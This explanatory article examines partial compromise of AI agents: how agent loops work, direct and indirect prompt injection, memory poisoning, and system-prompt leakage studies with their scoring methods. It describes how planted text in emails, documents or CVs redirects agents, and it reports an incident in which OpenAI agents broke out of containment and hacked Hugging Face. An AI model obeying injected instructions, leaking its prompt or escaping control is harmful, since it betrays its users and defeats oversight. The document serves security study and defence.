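# Partial compromise of AI agents: prompt leakage, misuse of a single tool and behavioural drift

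## How an AI agent works and how outside text can steer it

A partial compromise of an AI agent is a security failure in which an attacker extracts some information, triggers one action or gains some influence over the agent, but does not gain general control of it. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools and reading their results. Agents write software, operate web browsers and handle correspondence, which involves reading a lot of text that neither their developer nor their user wrote. Some of that text can change what they do next, and many of the ways to compromise an agent, fully or partially, rely on this.

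*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a hybrid of ordinary software and AI models. The language model plans and picks actions. Memory stores knowledge and a record of past actions. The agent reaches its environment, which may be a set of web pages, a file system or a database, through functions called tools. Retrieval tools collect information, for instance by searching or opening a file, while execution tools make changes, such as writing a file or sending an email.

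### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. A surrounding program, which engineers call the harness, turns that text into action. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives nearly the same account for agents that run on the company's Claude models:

1. The harness assembles the context, meaning all the text the model reads before its next step. At the start this is the developer's instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request.
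2. The model reads the context and produces either a final answer or a request to call a tool. The request names the tool and fills in its arguments: for an email tool, the recipient, subject and body.
3. The harness runs the tool, if the permissions allow it.
4. The harness appends the tool's result to the context and queries the model again.
5. The cycle repeats until the model answers without asking for a tool.

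The fourth step matters most for security. Each new prompt in Codex begins with an exact copy of the old one, so a web page that the agent opened on its third call is normally still in the context on its thirtieth. According to Bolin, a single request can set off hundreds of calls. Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. When the context window fills up, both companies' systems replace older history with a summary. Anthropic warns that this summary may omit specific instructions from early in the conversation, and advises developers to put lasting rules in a file that the harness reloads with every request. The agent can therefore lose a user's early warning during a long session even without an attacker.

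### An example: the office assistant

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant with tools to read the employee's inbox, search company documents, send email and write to its own memory. An employee asks it to answer a supplier's question about payment terms. The model calls the inbox tool, which adds the supplier's message to the context. It then searches the company documents, which adds passages from the finance handbook. It drafts a reply, sends it with the email tool, and writes a note to memory that this supplier prefers invoices in euros. By the end, the context holds text from the developer, the employee, the finance department and the supplier.

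The developer writes the system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's message and that the user usually cannot see. For the office assistant, these instructions might cover the tone of replies, confidentiality rules and when to use each tool.

Document search usually retrieves passages whose meaning is similar to the query's. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses a reference design in which a retriever converts the query into a list of numbers (an embedding), finds the stored passages whose numbers are closest to the query's, and appends those passages to the context. The results do not depend on who wrote a passage and, unless the developer connects the search to the company's access controls, they do not depend on whether the employee is allowed to read it.

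Memory can last for one session or persist across many. The office assistant's memory persists, so a note saved today can become part of the context next month, when the email that prompted it is no longer in the conversation.

Permissions decide which of the model's requests the harness carries out. In Anthropic's system, a developer can approve a tool in advance, block it, or require approval for each call. When the harness refuses a call, the model receives a rejection message and typically tries another route. These rules can run in ordinary software outside the model, where an email can't change them, but they restrict only the actions they cover. The sandbox in Codex, for example, confines only the agent's own command-line tool, and Bolin notes that tools from outside servers must enforce their own limits. A rule that simply allows the office assistant to send email also allows it to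 send harmful email.

Kim and colleagues rank agents by flexibility on seven dimensions and argue that greater flexibility generally gives attackers more opportunities. The office assistant is near the flexible end on five of them: anyone in the world can send it text, it reads private material, the model decides the order of work, it can act as well as answer, and its memory persists. Its fixed set of four tools is the main restraint. This is a fairly ordinary design for an assistant that people would want to use, so the trade-off between flexibility and security is hard to avoid.

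### One stream of text

Developers label the parts of the context. In Codex, every item in the initial prompt has a role, listed here from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user and assistant. Model makers train their models to respect this kind of ranking, called an instruction hierarchy, under which a model should treat tool results as information and never as instructions.

However, the labels are part of the same text as everything else. A model splits its context into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) points out that all tokens pass through the same attention mechanism, the part of the network that relates each token to the others. That mechanism does not mark which tokens are instructions and which are material to read. *AgentSecBench* (2026) contrasts this with a conventional program, where type systems,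 access checks and fixed control flow separate instructions from data. An agent often relies instead on a sentence in the prompt stating which part to trust.

Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the form's contents through a separate channel, which the database engine never interprets as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no such channel. They predict the next token from all the text so far, and he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

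*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on what happens inside the model. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained simple classifiers to tell the labels apart from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the labels. The researchers then applied them to an ordinary conversation about gardening, all of it labelled as user text. The classifiers gave passages in the style of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning and a probability of 2% of being user text, so the style had overridden the label. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, attacks also succeeded more often when the classifiers found more confusion about roles, from 2% of the time where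 they found the least to 70% where they found the most.

Training can make models less likely to obey commands hidden in outside text. When Ye and colleagues hid a plain command in a web page and asked agents to summarise the page, most of the models they tested obeyed in 0 to 2% of 100 trials, although one small open model obeyed in 26%. The attacker had only one attempt and could not revise it. The researchers also cite work in which human testers and attacks that adapt to the defence succeeded nearly 100% of the time against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. The two results are compatible if, as the researchers argue, models have mostly learned to recognise familiar attacks rather than to track where text came from.

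Several groups are trying to build the missing boundary. The LLMON project trains models on blocks with explicit types and identifiers, so that an instruction takes effect only when a separate call refers to it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) discusses layers of trust, with system text at the top and tool results at the bottom, but warns that if the separation holds only with some probability, an attacker can search for the exceptions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes today's delimiters and warnings as good engineering practice but not a hard boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) goes furthest and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past a separation that depends on the model. This conjecture is based on a long record of broken defences and has not been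 proved.

Better labels would also leave a practical difficulty, because a useful agent has to follow some of the instructions it finds. A coding agent follows the set-up steps in a project's documentation. An employee who tells the office assistant to "deal with the request in Maria's email" wants it to act on Maria's words. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by requiring every action to trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user, who may delegate trust to a particular piece of outside content within a limited scope. Under this rule, the assistant could reply to Maria on the strength of her email, but it could not act on instructions in the next message in the inbox.

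### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection covers attacks that exploit the missing boundary. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into the agent's own input, either as the user or by altering part of what the user submits. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in outside content, such as an email or web page, and the agent follows them after reading it. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs, and an applicant who, without logging in to anything, hides a line of text in a CV telling the system to approve it. Likewise, an outsider can reach the office assistant with only the employee's email address and a reason for the assistant to open the message.

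Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, brought the term "prompt injection" into wide use in September 2022, and has since credited an online poster, himbodhisattva, with using it four months earlier. Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, studied two direct attacks on GPT-3: goal hijacking, which replaces the model's task, and prompt leaking, which extracts its instructions. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat and their own test applications. They also foresaw attacks on personal assistants that read and send email, and injections that persist between sessions by copying themselves into an agent's memory.

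Qu and colleagues distinguish three ways outside text can do harm. In one, attribution confusion, the agent treats planted text as a command from its user. For example, the office assistant forwards a file because an email contains an instruction to do so. In another, a data flow violation, information goes somewhere it should not, even though each tool call looks like part of the task. For example, the assistant sends a colleague the report the employee asked for but includes a password from another document.

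Judgement manipulation needs no command at all. A supplier's brochure describes its product as the experts' favourite, and the assistant ranks that supplier first. Qu and colleagues give a formal condition for resisting this. Let q be the user's request, d the outside data the agent must read, and J(q, d) the agent's decision. Let δ be an addition to the data that has no bearing on the correct answer, such as the line of self-praise. The agent's judgement is sound if

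J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

for every such addition, where ⊕ means inserting δ into d. The condition is demanding, and in practice someone has to decide what counts as irrelevant, which is easy for empty praise and much less so for a selective list of true facts. It also marks the limit of the whole effort to separate instructions from data. An agent that never obeyed a planted command could still fail this test, because it has to read the brochure to compare the suppliers.

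### From insertion to effect

An attack on an agent can unfold over minutes or over months. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, a review of 98 sources on malicious attacks, divide the process into six stages. Here they are with the office assistant as the target:

1. **Insertion.** The attacker puts misleading content where an agent may find it. An outsider emails the company a brochure that contains a planted instruction, and a colleague files it among the company documents.
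2. **Exposure and selection.** The agent comes across the content. In the spring, an employee asks the assistant to compare suppliers, and the document search returns a passage from the brochure.
3. **Interpretation and planning.** The model treats the passage as an instruction, as evidence or as an authority.
4. **Activation and action.** The content produces a side effect. The assistant sends an email that the employee did not ask for.
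5. **Persistence and propagation.** The influence outlasts the task or spreads. The assistant writes a note to memory that repeats the brochure's claim, or its email carries the planted text to a colleague's assistant.
6. **Detection, containment and recovery.** Someone notices the email. The security team suspends the assistant's permission to send, removes the brochure from the index and cleans the memory.

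An attack does not have to pass through every stage. If the assistant only ranks the supplier too highly, the harm occurs in the third stage and no suspicious tool call appears in the logs. If the planted text arrives in an email that the assistant summarises immediately, the first four stages can take less than a minute.

Delayed attacks are harder to deal with. Of the 34 published attacks on memory or retrieval that Truong-Le and colleagues catalogued, 31 took effect only when the agent later retrieved or recalled the planted content. This count doesn't measure how often such attacks happen in the field, but it explains why the researchers warn that scanning a single exchange can miss an attack that depends on a later one.

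*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a delayed attack of this kind on ChatGPT's Mac application. A malicious document or website could plant instructions in the application's long-term memory, which then caused it to send all of the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. One exposure to the hostile text was enough. Closing the page did not help because the instructions were already stored in memory, just as deleting the brochure from the company's files would leave the office assistant's note in place.

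## What counts as a partial compromise

Describing a partial compromise requires stating what the attacker gains, how much of the agent's authority the attacker can reach, and how long the gain lasts. The planted memory in ChatGPT's Mac application, for example, gave the attacker a narrow but long-lasting gain, which has no obvious place on a single scale from harmless to full takeover.

### Gain, reach and duration

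An attacker can obtain information, trigger an action or influence an answer. The office assistant might reveal a passage from the finance handbook, send one email nobody asked for, or rank a supplier higher than the evidence supports. Influence is the hardest to recognise, because the assistant's answer may look reasonable.

An attacker's reach depends on what the agent is permitted to do before someone has to approve a further step. In a full takeover, the attacker can direct all of those actions and picks the goal. In a partial compromise, the attacker cannot direct all of them.

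The share of P that the attacker controls is a poor guide to the danger. Someone who takes over an agent that can only look up train times can do less harm than someone who controls a single payment tool in a finance department. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an AI industry body, similarly notes that the same prompt injection may have little effect on an agent in a tight sandbox, but could lead to data theft or unauthorised system changes if the agent has broad access to files and stored credentials.

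Dehghantanha and Homayoun record where each type of attack persists. An injected prompt normally lasts for the session, while a poisoned document stays in the search index and a false note stays in memory. But nobody can make an attacker forget stolen information. A company can make a leaked password useless by replacing it, but it can't do the same for a leaked contract.

Partial compromise is also different from partial control of the context, which is where most attacks begin. Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, use partial control to define a vulnerability in an agent's language model. Let m be the model, C its context at some step, and C(a) the same context with the attacker's text a inserted. The attacker exploits the vulnerability when

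m(C(a)) ≠ m(C)

or in words, when the inserted text changes the model's output. Models can respond differently to identical input, so the researchers run each attack several times.

This condition covers everything from one altered sentence to a full takeover, so it detects a compromise without measuring its extent. Bazinska and colleagues also score each output from 0 to 1 for how well it achieves the attacker's objective. An attack that aims only to extract the system prompt can score 1 and still be a partial compromise.

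### Comparison with attack taxonomies

Published taxonomies mostly classify attacks by what the attacker wants and how the attack arrives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list seven goals and Bazinska and colleagues list six objectives, and neither list has a category for partial compromise. Most of their categories fit one of the three gains, though the match is approximate:

| Gain | Goals in Dehghantanha and Homayoun | Objectives in Bazinska and colleagues |
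|---|---|---|
| Information | Data exfiltration and privacy leakage | Data exfiltration |
| An action | Privilege escalation, resource abuse, fraud | System and tool compromise |
| Influence | Integrity subversion, persistence | Decision and behaviour manipulation, content injection |

Three categories remain. Supply-chain compromise, such as tampering with a plugin before the agent installs it, can lead to any of the gains. Content policy bypass is usually a jailbreak by the user. Denial of service probably belongs under influence, since the attacker has changed what the agent does. It fits badly there because an attacker who traps an agent in an expensive loop learns nothing and gets no useful work out of it, although the user still pays the bill.

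OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, also classifies by type. Its 2025 top ten for language model applications includes system prompt leakage, as Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*. Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite two more OWASP entries, weaknesses in embeddings and unbounded consumption of resources. Each can be trivial or severe. Unbounded consumption, for example, could mean a slightly larger bill or an exhausted budget.

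### Full takeover, jailbreaks and ordinary errors

An attacker who can make the office assistant send one prewritten email has partially compromised it. In a full takeover, the attacker can keep supplying new instructions and have the assistant carry them out with every tool it has. Many attacks fall between these, and some progress from partial compromise to full takeover. Bazinska and colleagues break multi-step attacks into chains of single model calls, and the attacker must succeed at each one. On this view, a full takeover can consist of several partial compromises, and a security team that interrupts it halfway will find only a partial compromise.

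A jailbreak, in which a user persuades a model to produce something its provider's rules forbid, isn't a partial compromise in the sense used here. The provider's policy has failed, but the user gets what they asked for and nobody has turned the agent against them.

A user can still be an attacker, for example by extracting a hidden system prompt that belongs to an application's developer or by persuading a support agent to display another customer's order. A useful test is whether the user gains information or authority that someone else controls and did not grant. The same technique can therefore count as an attack in one case and not in another, depending on what it obtains.

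An ordinary error involves no attacker. Following the formula above, an investigator can remove the suspect text and see whether the agent still does the same thing. If it does, or if there was no suspect text, the agent made a mistake, however serious the harm. The Frontier Model Forum treats attacks and accidental harm together as problems of agent security, partly because many of the same controls limit both. This is sensible when designing permissions, but the distinction matters more after an incident, because in an attack there is planted text to find and the attacker may try again.

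### Four hard cases

Prompt leakage means disclosure to someone not meant to have the text, so extracting a system prompt that the vendor already publishes on its website is not a partial compromise. However, the prompt in a running product may include unpublished material, such as a business customer's own instructions or a list of internal tools, and disclosure of that material would count. Extracting even the published text shows the developer that the agent will repeat its context to strangers, which matters if the context later contains a secret.

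The number of tools an attacker misuses is a bad measure of how far an agent is compromised, because a single tool can give broad access. With a command shell, an agent can read files, run programs and, unless something prevents it, connect to the internet. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a coding assistant that sets up a software project and finds an instruction, hidden in the project's documentation, to download and run a hostile program. If the assistant obeys, the attacker has misused one tool once, but the program now runs with whatever access the shell had, and any file it writes can help the attacker get back in later. This is close to a full takeover if the shell is unrestricted, though the compromise may remain partial if the shell runs in a sandbox with no network access and no credentials.

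Passwords can also leak without an attacker. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an AI coding assistant that could not find a configuration file during a routine code review, so it collected the variables stored on the computer instead and leaked live passwords. In a similar case, *AI Coding Agents Expose 13,000 Internal Images on GitHub* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the security firm Glow Labs found internal images from more than 300 organisations in public view after coding agents used public workarounds to share screenshots. Both are errors under this definition. A thief who later found the passwords would have the same information as an attacker, but would not have influenced the agent.

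The hardest case is the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that OpenAI's agents carried it out after breaking out of containment.

The intrusion at Hugging Face was into the company's own systems, not into an agent acting for it. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but no outsider gained control of them. On the usual reading of "attacker", the incident was therefore neither a partial compromise nor a full takeover, though it was far more serious than most incidents that do qualify.

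It is less clear whether an agent has been compromised when the influence comes from another agent. If an AI agent can count as an attacker, a message from it that draws a second agent into a break-in looks like an indirect prompt injection. It makes sense to count AI agents as attackers because harmful text in the context poses the same problem whether a person or a program wrote it. But if the second agent would have joined anyway, the message did not compromise it.

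### Does partial mean minor?

It is tempting to treat a partial compromise as a small problem because the attacker did not get everything. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. The attacker controls only a small part of what the agent can do.
2. A small part of the agent's authority can cause only small harm.
3. The gain happens once and soon ends.
4. The gain does not help the attacker obtain anything more.

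If all four are true, the compromise is minor. They hold reasonably well when an injection makes a sandboxed agent write one odd sentence in a summary that a person then checks. Extracting a prompt that the vendor already publishes is even more clearly minor, because the attacker gains nothing.

A single tool can make up much of an agent's authority, as the command shell does. The payment tool may be only a small part of what the finance agent can do, but misusing it can still cause serious harm because one transfer can be large and hard to reverse.

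The assumption that an attacker's gain soon ends fails when the agent's memory is poisoned, as in the attack on ChatGPT's Mac application. It can also fail when behavioural drift repeats a small effect many times. A slight preference for one supplier may hardly matter in a single purchase, but it adds up if the assistant advises a hundred employees for a year.

The idea that a small gain leads nowhere is probably the weakest of the four. Dehghantanha and Homayoun separate enablers, which give the attacker more leverage (persistence, privilege escalation), from outcomes, which are the harm itself (data theft, fraud). A leaked prompt can be both, because it exposes the developer's work and may reveal which tools exist and how the agent decides to use them. Yang and colleagues cite a disclosed flaw in the coding agent Windsurf that let attackers use leaked prompt logic to misuse a tool and extract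 configuration files.

The argument assumes an attacker with limited control, so it doesn't cover accidental leaks or the Hugging Face break-in. The coding assistant's passwords could give a thief access to production systems, so the harm may be large even though no attacker had any control over the assistant. Calling either incident "not a compromise" describes its cause and doesn't imply that it was minor.

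### Severity ratings and bug bounties

Vendors already have to make these judgements when researchers report flaws. Yang and colleagues disclosed prompt leaks to the six companies behind the platforms in their study of 1,200 applications, and all six acknowledged the reports. Alibaba and Baidu rated the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities and paid or credited the researchers under their bounty schemes. The other four, including OpenAI, gave no formal severity rating.

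Yang and colleagues quote OpenAI's policy that model safety issues fit poorly in a bug bounty programme because "they are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Bazinska and colleagues give this view some support. They describe such vulnerabilities as insecure features rather than bugs to patch, since an agent's ability to follow instructions in ordinary language also makes it useful. A conventional bounty works best when a company can reproduce a flaw, pay for it once and fix it, but a rephrased request may still extract a prompt after a vendor has blocked one way of doing so.

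This is a reason to doubt that bounties suit the problem, but it has little to do with how much harm a leak causes, which is what a severity rating estimates. OpenAI's policy is about whether a fix exists, so a company could consistently rate a leak as medium severity and still consider it a poor fit for its bounty.

The medium rating covers very different disclosures. Most leaked prompts in the study revealed how the application worked, which mainly helps someone copy it. A few contained live credentials. One, from a travel-planning application, included the key to a mapping service, which would let a stranger use the service at the developer's expense. Two leaks that exploit the same weakness can therefore deserve different ratings, depending on what the developer put in the prompt.

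Dehghantanha and Homayoun use security properties that help separate the cases. A leaked prompt is a loss of confidentiality, an unwanted email or biased ranking is a loss of integrity, and an agent stuck in a loop is a loss of availability. Scoring each property separately is easy for a leaked key or a single bad email. It is harder for drift, where the loss of integrity in any one answer may be too small to notice, and for a flaw whose effect depends on tools that each customer connects later.

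### When the law requires a report

Two US states have written definitions of a reportable AI incident, and both set the bar far above an ordinary partial compromise. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, applies to frontier developers: companies that train, or have begun to train, general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

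- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their modification or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

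A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be one of the listed kinds, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

A leaked system prompt meets none of these conditions, because a prompt is not part of the weights and disclosing it injures nobody by itself. One unwanted email or a slanted recommendation would normally not meet them either. An injected agent may well mislead its user, but the deception clause covers only deceiving the developer.

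Exceptions are possible. If planted text caused a hospital's agent to change a dose and a patient was hurt, the developer would have to decide whether it had lost control of the model. SB 53 does not define "loss of control", so the answer isn't obvious. The duty to report falls on the company that trained the model, so a firm that builds an office assistant on somebody else's model has no such duty under the act, although members of the public can submit reports.

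New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The bill text has the same four-part definition and the same catastrophic thresholds. The main difference is speed:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it did |
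| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Typical prompt leak reportable? | No | No |

New York's shorter deadline therefore requires developers to report sooner, but it doesn't expand the kinds of incident they must report. Large developers that fail to report face civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Pho reports that California considered the Hugging Face break-in to be below the state's threshold. OpenAI later called for a stronger law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. The company wanted lawmakers to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards", as quoted by Chen (2026) in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. An incident that isn't reportable can still lead to legal action. LAist's *California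 is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the hack in November 2026, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to it.

A practical argument for a high threshold is that a duty to report every prompt leak would bury the few incidents that need urgent attention. More than 80% of the applications that Yang and colleagues tested leaked their prompts. But a threshold that excludes the Hugging Face break-in also deprives the state of evidence about serious failures that injure nobody. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, argues that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A middle tier could cover unauthorised access to other organisations' systems or leaks of working credentials, but exclude leaked prompts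 that contain nothing sensitive.

The public will learn little about individual cases even from the reports that companies must file. Both laws exempt these reports from public-records requests and instead provide for annual summaries of anonymised, aggregated information, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

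## Leakage of the system prompt

A system prompt can leak whole or in fragments. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) define leakage to include word-for-word copies, near copies and restatements with the same meaning, and note that an attacker can piece any of these together from several replies. Someone could reconstruct most of the office assistant's prompt by asking which topics it avoids, then which tools it has, then how it ranks suppliers.

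### How researchers score a leak

Researchers who know the real prompt can compare it with the agent's reply. Let P be the prompt and R the reply. These are the usual scores:

| Score | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Whether R is identical to P | One changed word turns a success into a failure |
| Substring match | Whether the whole of P appears unbroken somewhere in R | Misses every partial leak |
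| ROUGE-L recall | The share of P's words that appear in R in the same order, with gaps allowed | Gives filler words the same weight as a password |
| Semantic similarity | How close the embeddings of P and R are | A refusal that discusses the same subject can score well |
| Judge model | Another language model's rating of how much R reveals | Depends on the judge |

Substring match sounds like a test for fragments, but in Nayan and colleagues' definition the substring is the entire prompt. For the two graded text comparisons, the formulas are

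ROUGE-L recall = LCS(P, R) / |P|

semantic similarity = e(P) · e(R) / (‖e(P)‖ ‖e(R)‖)

where LCS is the length of the longest sequence of words that both texts share in order, |P| is the number of words in the prompt, and e turns a text into an embedding. Researchers then have to choose a cut-off. In *PSM* (2025), which proposes a defence, an attack succeeds if recall exceeds 0.9 or if a judge model finds that the reply paraphrases the original prompt.

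These scores work much better for leaks of the whole prompt than for leaks of a fragment. Suppose the office assistant's prompt is 1,000 words long and includes a ten-word line with the password to the document store. An attacker who obtains only that line has a recall of 0.01, which counts as a failure. The company would much rather leak the other 990 words, but an attacker who obtained those would have a recall of 0.99, which counts as a success.

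Word overlap is even less reliable for long prompts. According to *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026), repeated passages and common words can inflate the score of a reply that misses the instructions controlling what the agent does. The paper proposes also checking for structural keywords, such as operational terms and behavioural constraints, and measuring how much the extracted text helps a later attack. The second measure is more relevant to defenders, but its result depends on which later attack the researchers try.

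Exact matching can also miss leaks that convey the content in different words. In *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026), which studied private information in agent systems rather than system prompts, researchers read 200 sampled outputs and found 100 leaks, 12 of which contained no exact match. Semantic similarity, by contrast, can overstate leakage. When Yang and colleagues tested their own defence on one small model, the judge's scores for the replies averaged only 1.57 on a scale from 1 (least revealing) to 10, yet the replies' semantic similarity to the prompt was 0.41. The model often explained its refusals, and the explanations resembled the prompt.

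### Why a fragment can matter

A working password is useful to an attacker however short it is, and the attacker can easily test it by using it. Someone who extracts a whole prompt has never seen the original, so they cannot check in the same way whether the model made the text up.

Other short fragments narrow the attacker's search. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* describes a prompt that names the type of database behind a tool, from which an attacker can learn what kind of SQL injection to attempt. An attacker can also learn which role to aim for from a single line stating that administrators can modify user records.

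In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) tested whether models would leak a fragment of their system prompt. They took 363 models from OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies, and gave each a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to persuade each model to reveal the code, and could adapt its messages as it went. It succeeded with 296 models. The researchers discarded 17 others and listed the remaining 50 as pending, so those 50 might still reveal the code in a longer attempt.

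A model was counted among the 296 if it disclosed the code even once, so it may refuse most of the time. The code was also meaningless, and Serpa and colleagues caution that their result does not show that the same models would consistently leak sensitive data. However, a single disclosure is enough for an attacker who wants a password.

### Leakage in 1,200 deployed applications

In a June 2026 study, Yang and colleagues attacked prompts that developers had written for real products, whereas Serpa and colleagues attacked prompts they had written themselves. Yang and colleagues chose 200 applications on each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, Alibaba's Tongyi, Baidu's AgentBuilder and Tencent's Yuanqi. The applications varied in popularity, function and category. The researchers sent each one a collection of extraction queries already in circulation, and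 repeated each query ten times.

Yang and colleagues found leaks in 1,064 of the 1,200 applications, or 89%. The rate ranged from 81% to 93.5% across the six platforms, so none came close to preventing leaks. These figures are for an attacker with many attempts, and a single question could be much less likely to work. Four of the platforms support tools and workflows, while the GPT Store and Poe mainly host applications that consist of little more than a prompt. Yang and colleagues do not say which platform had which rate, so the published figures can't show whether agents leak more than simpler chatbots.

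An earlier study of a single platform found a similar rate. Ogundoyin and colleagues (2025), as cited by Serpa and colleagues, judged 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs vulnerable to prompt extraction.

#### Confirming a leak without seeing the prompt

Yang and colleagues could not look up the real prompts because the developers keep them hidden. Where they could find contact details, they asked the developer whether a suspected prompt was genuine. Otherwise, they marked it as a candidate if it appeared in at least seven of ten replies to the same query, with the same meaning each time. Two researchers then reviewed the logs separately, and both had to agree.

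The reasoning is that a model inventing a prompt would probably invent a different one each time. This makes random invention unlikely, but it leaves some other possibilities open:

- The model may make the same guess repeatedly. An application's description and behaviour are the same in all ten runs, and a model could infer a plausible prompt from them.
- The text may be a decoy. One known defence plants a false prompt for attackers to find, and a model would repeat the decoy just as consistently.
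- The text may be incomplete. Ten matching replies can all omit the same paragraph.

The two reviewers could judge whether the replies agreed, but they had no original prompt to compare them with. Yang and colleagues disclosed leaks directly to 368 developers, so most of the 1,064 verdicts probably rest on the consistency check. The check can also miss real leaks, because it excludes a leak that appears in only half of the replies.

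A moderate number of false positives would not change the overall finding. If a fifth of the 1,064 positives were false, 71% of the applications would still have leaked.

#### Instructions not to leak

About 52% of the leaking applications, or roughly 553, had prompts that told the model to keep its instructions private. This figure alone doesn't show that such instructions are useless, because the study does not give the corresponding share among the 136 applications that did not leak. The instructions may have stopped some attacks, but they did not stop most determined ones. At least about 80% of the applications with such an instruction leaked, since the rate would be 553 out of 689 even if all 136 of the others had one.

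#### What the prompts contained

| Content | Share of leaking applications | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Task specifications and operating rules | 100% | 1,064 |
| Workflow details, such as how the application calls its tools | 5.1% | 54 |
| Knowledge-base content, including private documents | 4.7% | 50 |
| Developers' personal data, such as phone numbers and home addresses | 2.9% | 31 |
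| Access secrets, such as API keys and private service addresses | 1.6% | 17 |
| Internal rules for resisting jailbreaks and injections | 0.8% | 8 or 9 |

One prompt can fall into several categories, so the rows can't be added up. Access secrets are rare, but 17 sets of exposed credentials is a lot for a sample of this size. The exposure is serious because a stranger could have extracted any of them through an ordinary chat window.

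Many of the developers who replied to the researchers were surprised that users could extract a prompt. Some then removed personal information or revoked credentials.

### Why the instructions fail

Yang and colleagues trace the failure to what they call attention drift. When a language model generates a token, it gives each earlier token in its context a weight, which determines how much that earlier token influences the new one. In a successful attack, weight shifts from the instruction not to leak the prompt to the attacker's question.

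To measure this, the researchers defined the defence attention ratio,

DAR = A_def / (A_def + A_adv)

where A_def is the average attention on the tokens of the defensive instruction and A_adv is the average on the tokens of the attacker's query. A ratio of 0.5 means that the two get equal attention per token. The researchers combined 10 system prompts, 100 defensive instructions and 200 attack queries, giving 200,000 tests for each of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The ratio tended to be lower when the attack succeeded than when it failed, and the difference was already present at the first token of the reply.

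They then traced where in the network the imbalance arises. The model's internal representations of the two texts have almost the same magnitude. A gap appears when the model scores each token by how well it matches what the model is about to write. A question asking for the instructions matches an answer more closely than a rule against giving one does. The model then turns these scores into weights with the softmax function, which enlarges the gap because it takes the exponential of each score.

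Most scores are negative and contribute little after this step. Let ρ be the share of a text's tokens with non-negative scores, μ the average of those scores and n the number of tokens. The ratio between the attention on the attacker's query (a) and on the defensive instruction (d) is then approximately

exp(μ_a − μ_d) × (n_a ρ_a) / (n_d ρ_d)

In Mistral, for example, 8.7% of the attacker's tokens had non-negative scores, with an average of 0.616. For the defensive instruction, the figures were 5.8% and 0.523. Per token, the formula gives the attacker an advantage of about 1.6 to 1, compared with only about 1.2 to 1 for the two Llama models. These averages are too small to explain the study's most striking examples, where the defensive instruction gets almost no attention. A few tokens with unusually high scores probably account for much of the difference.

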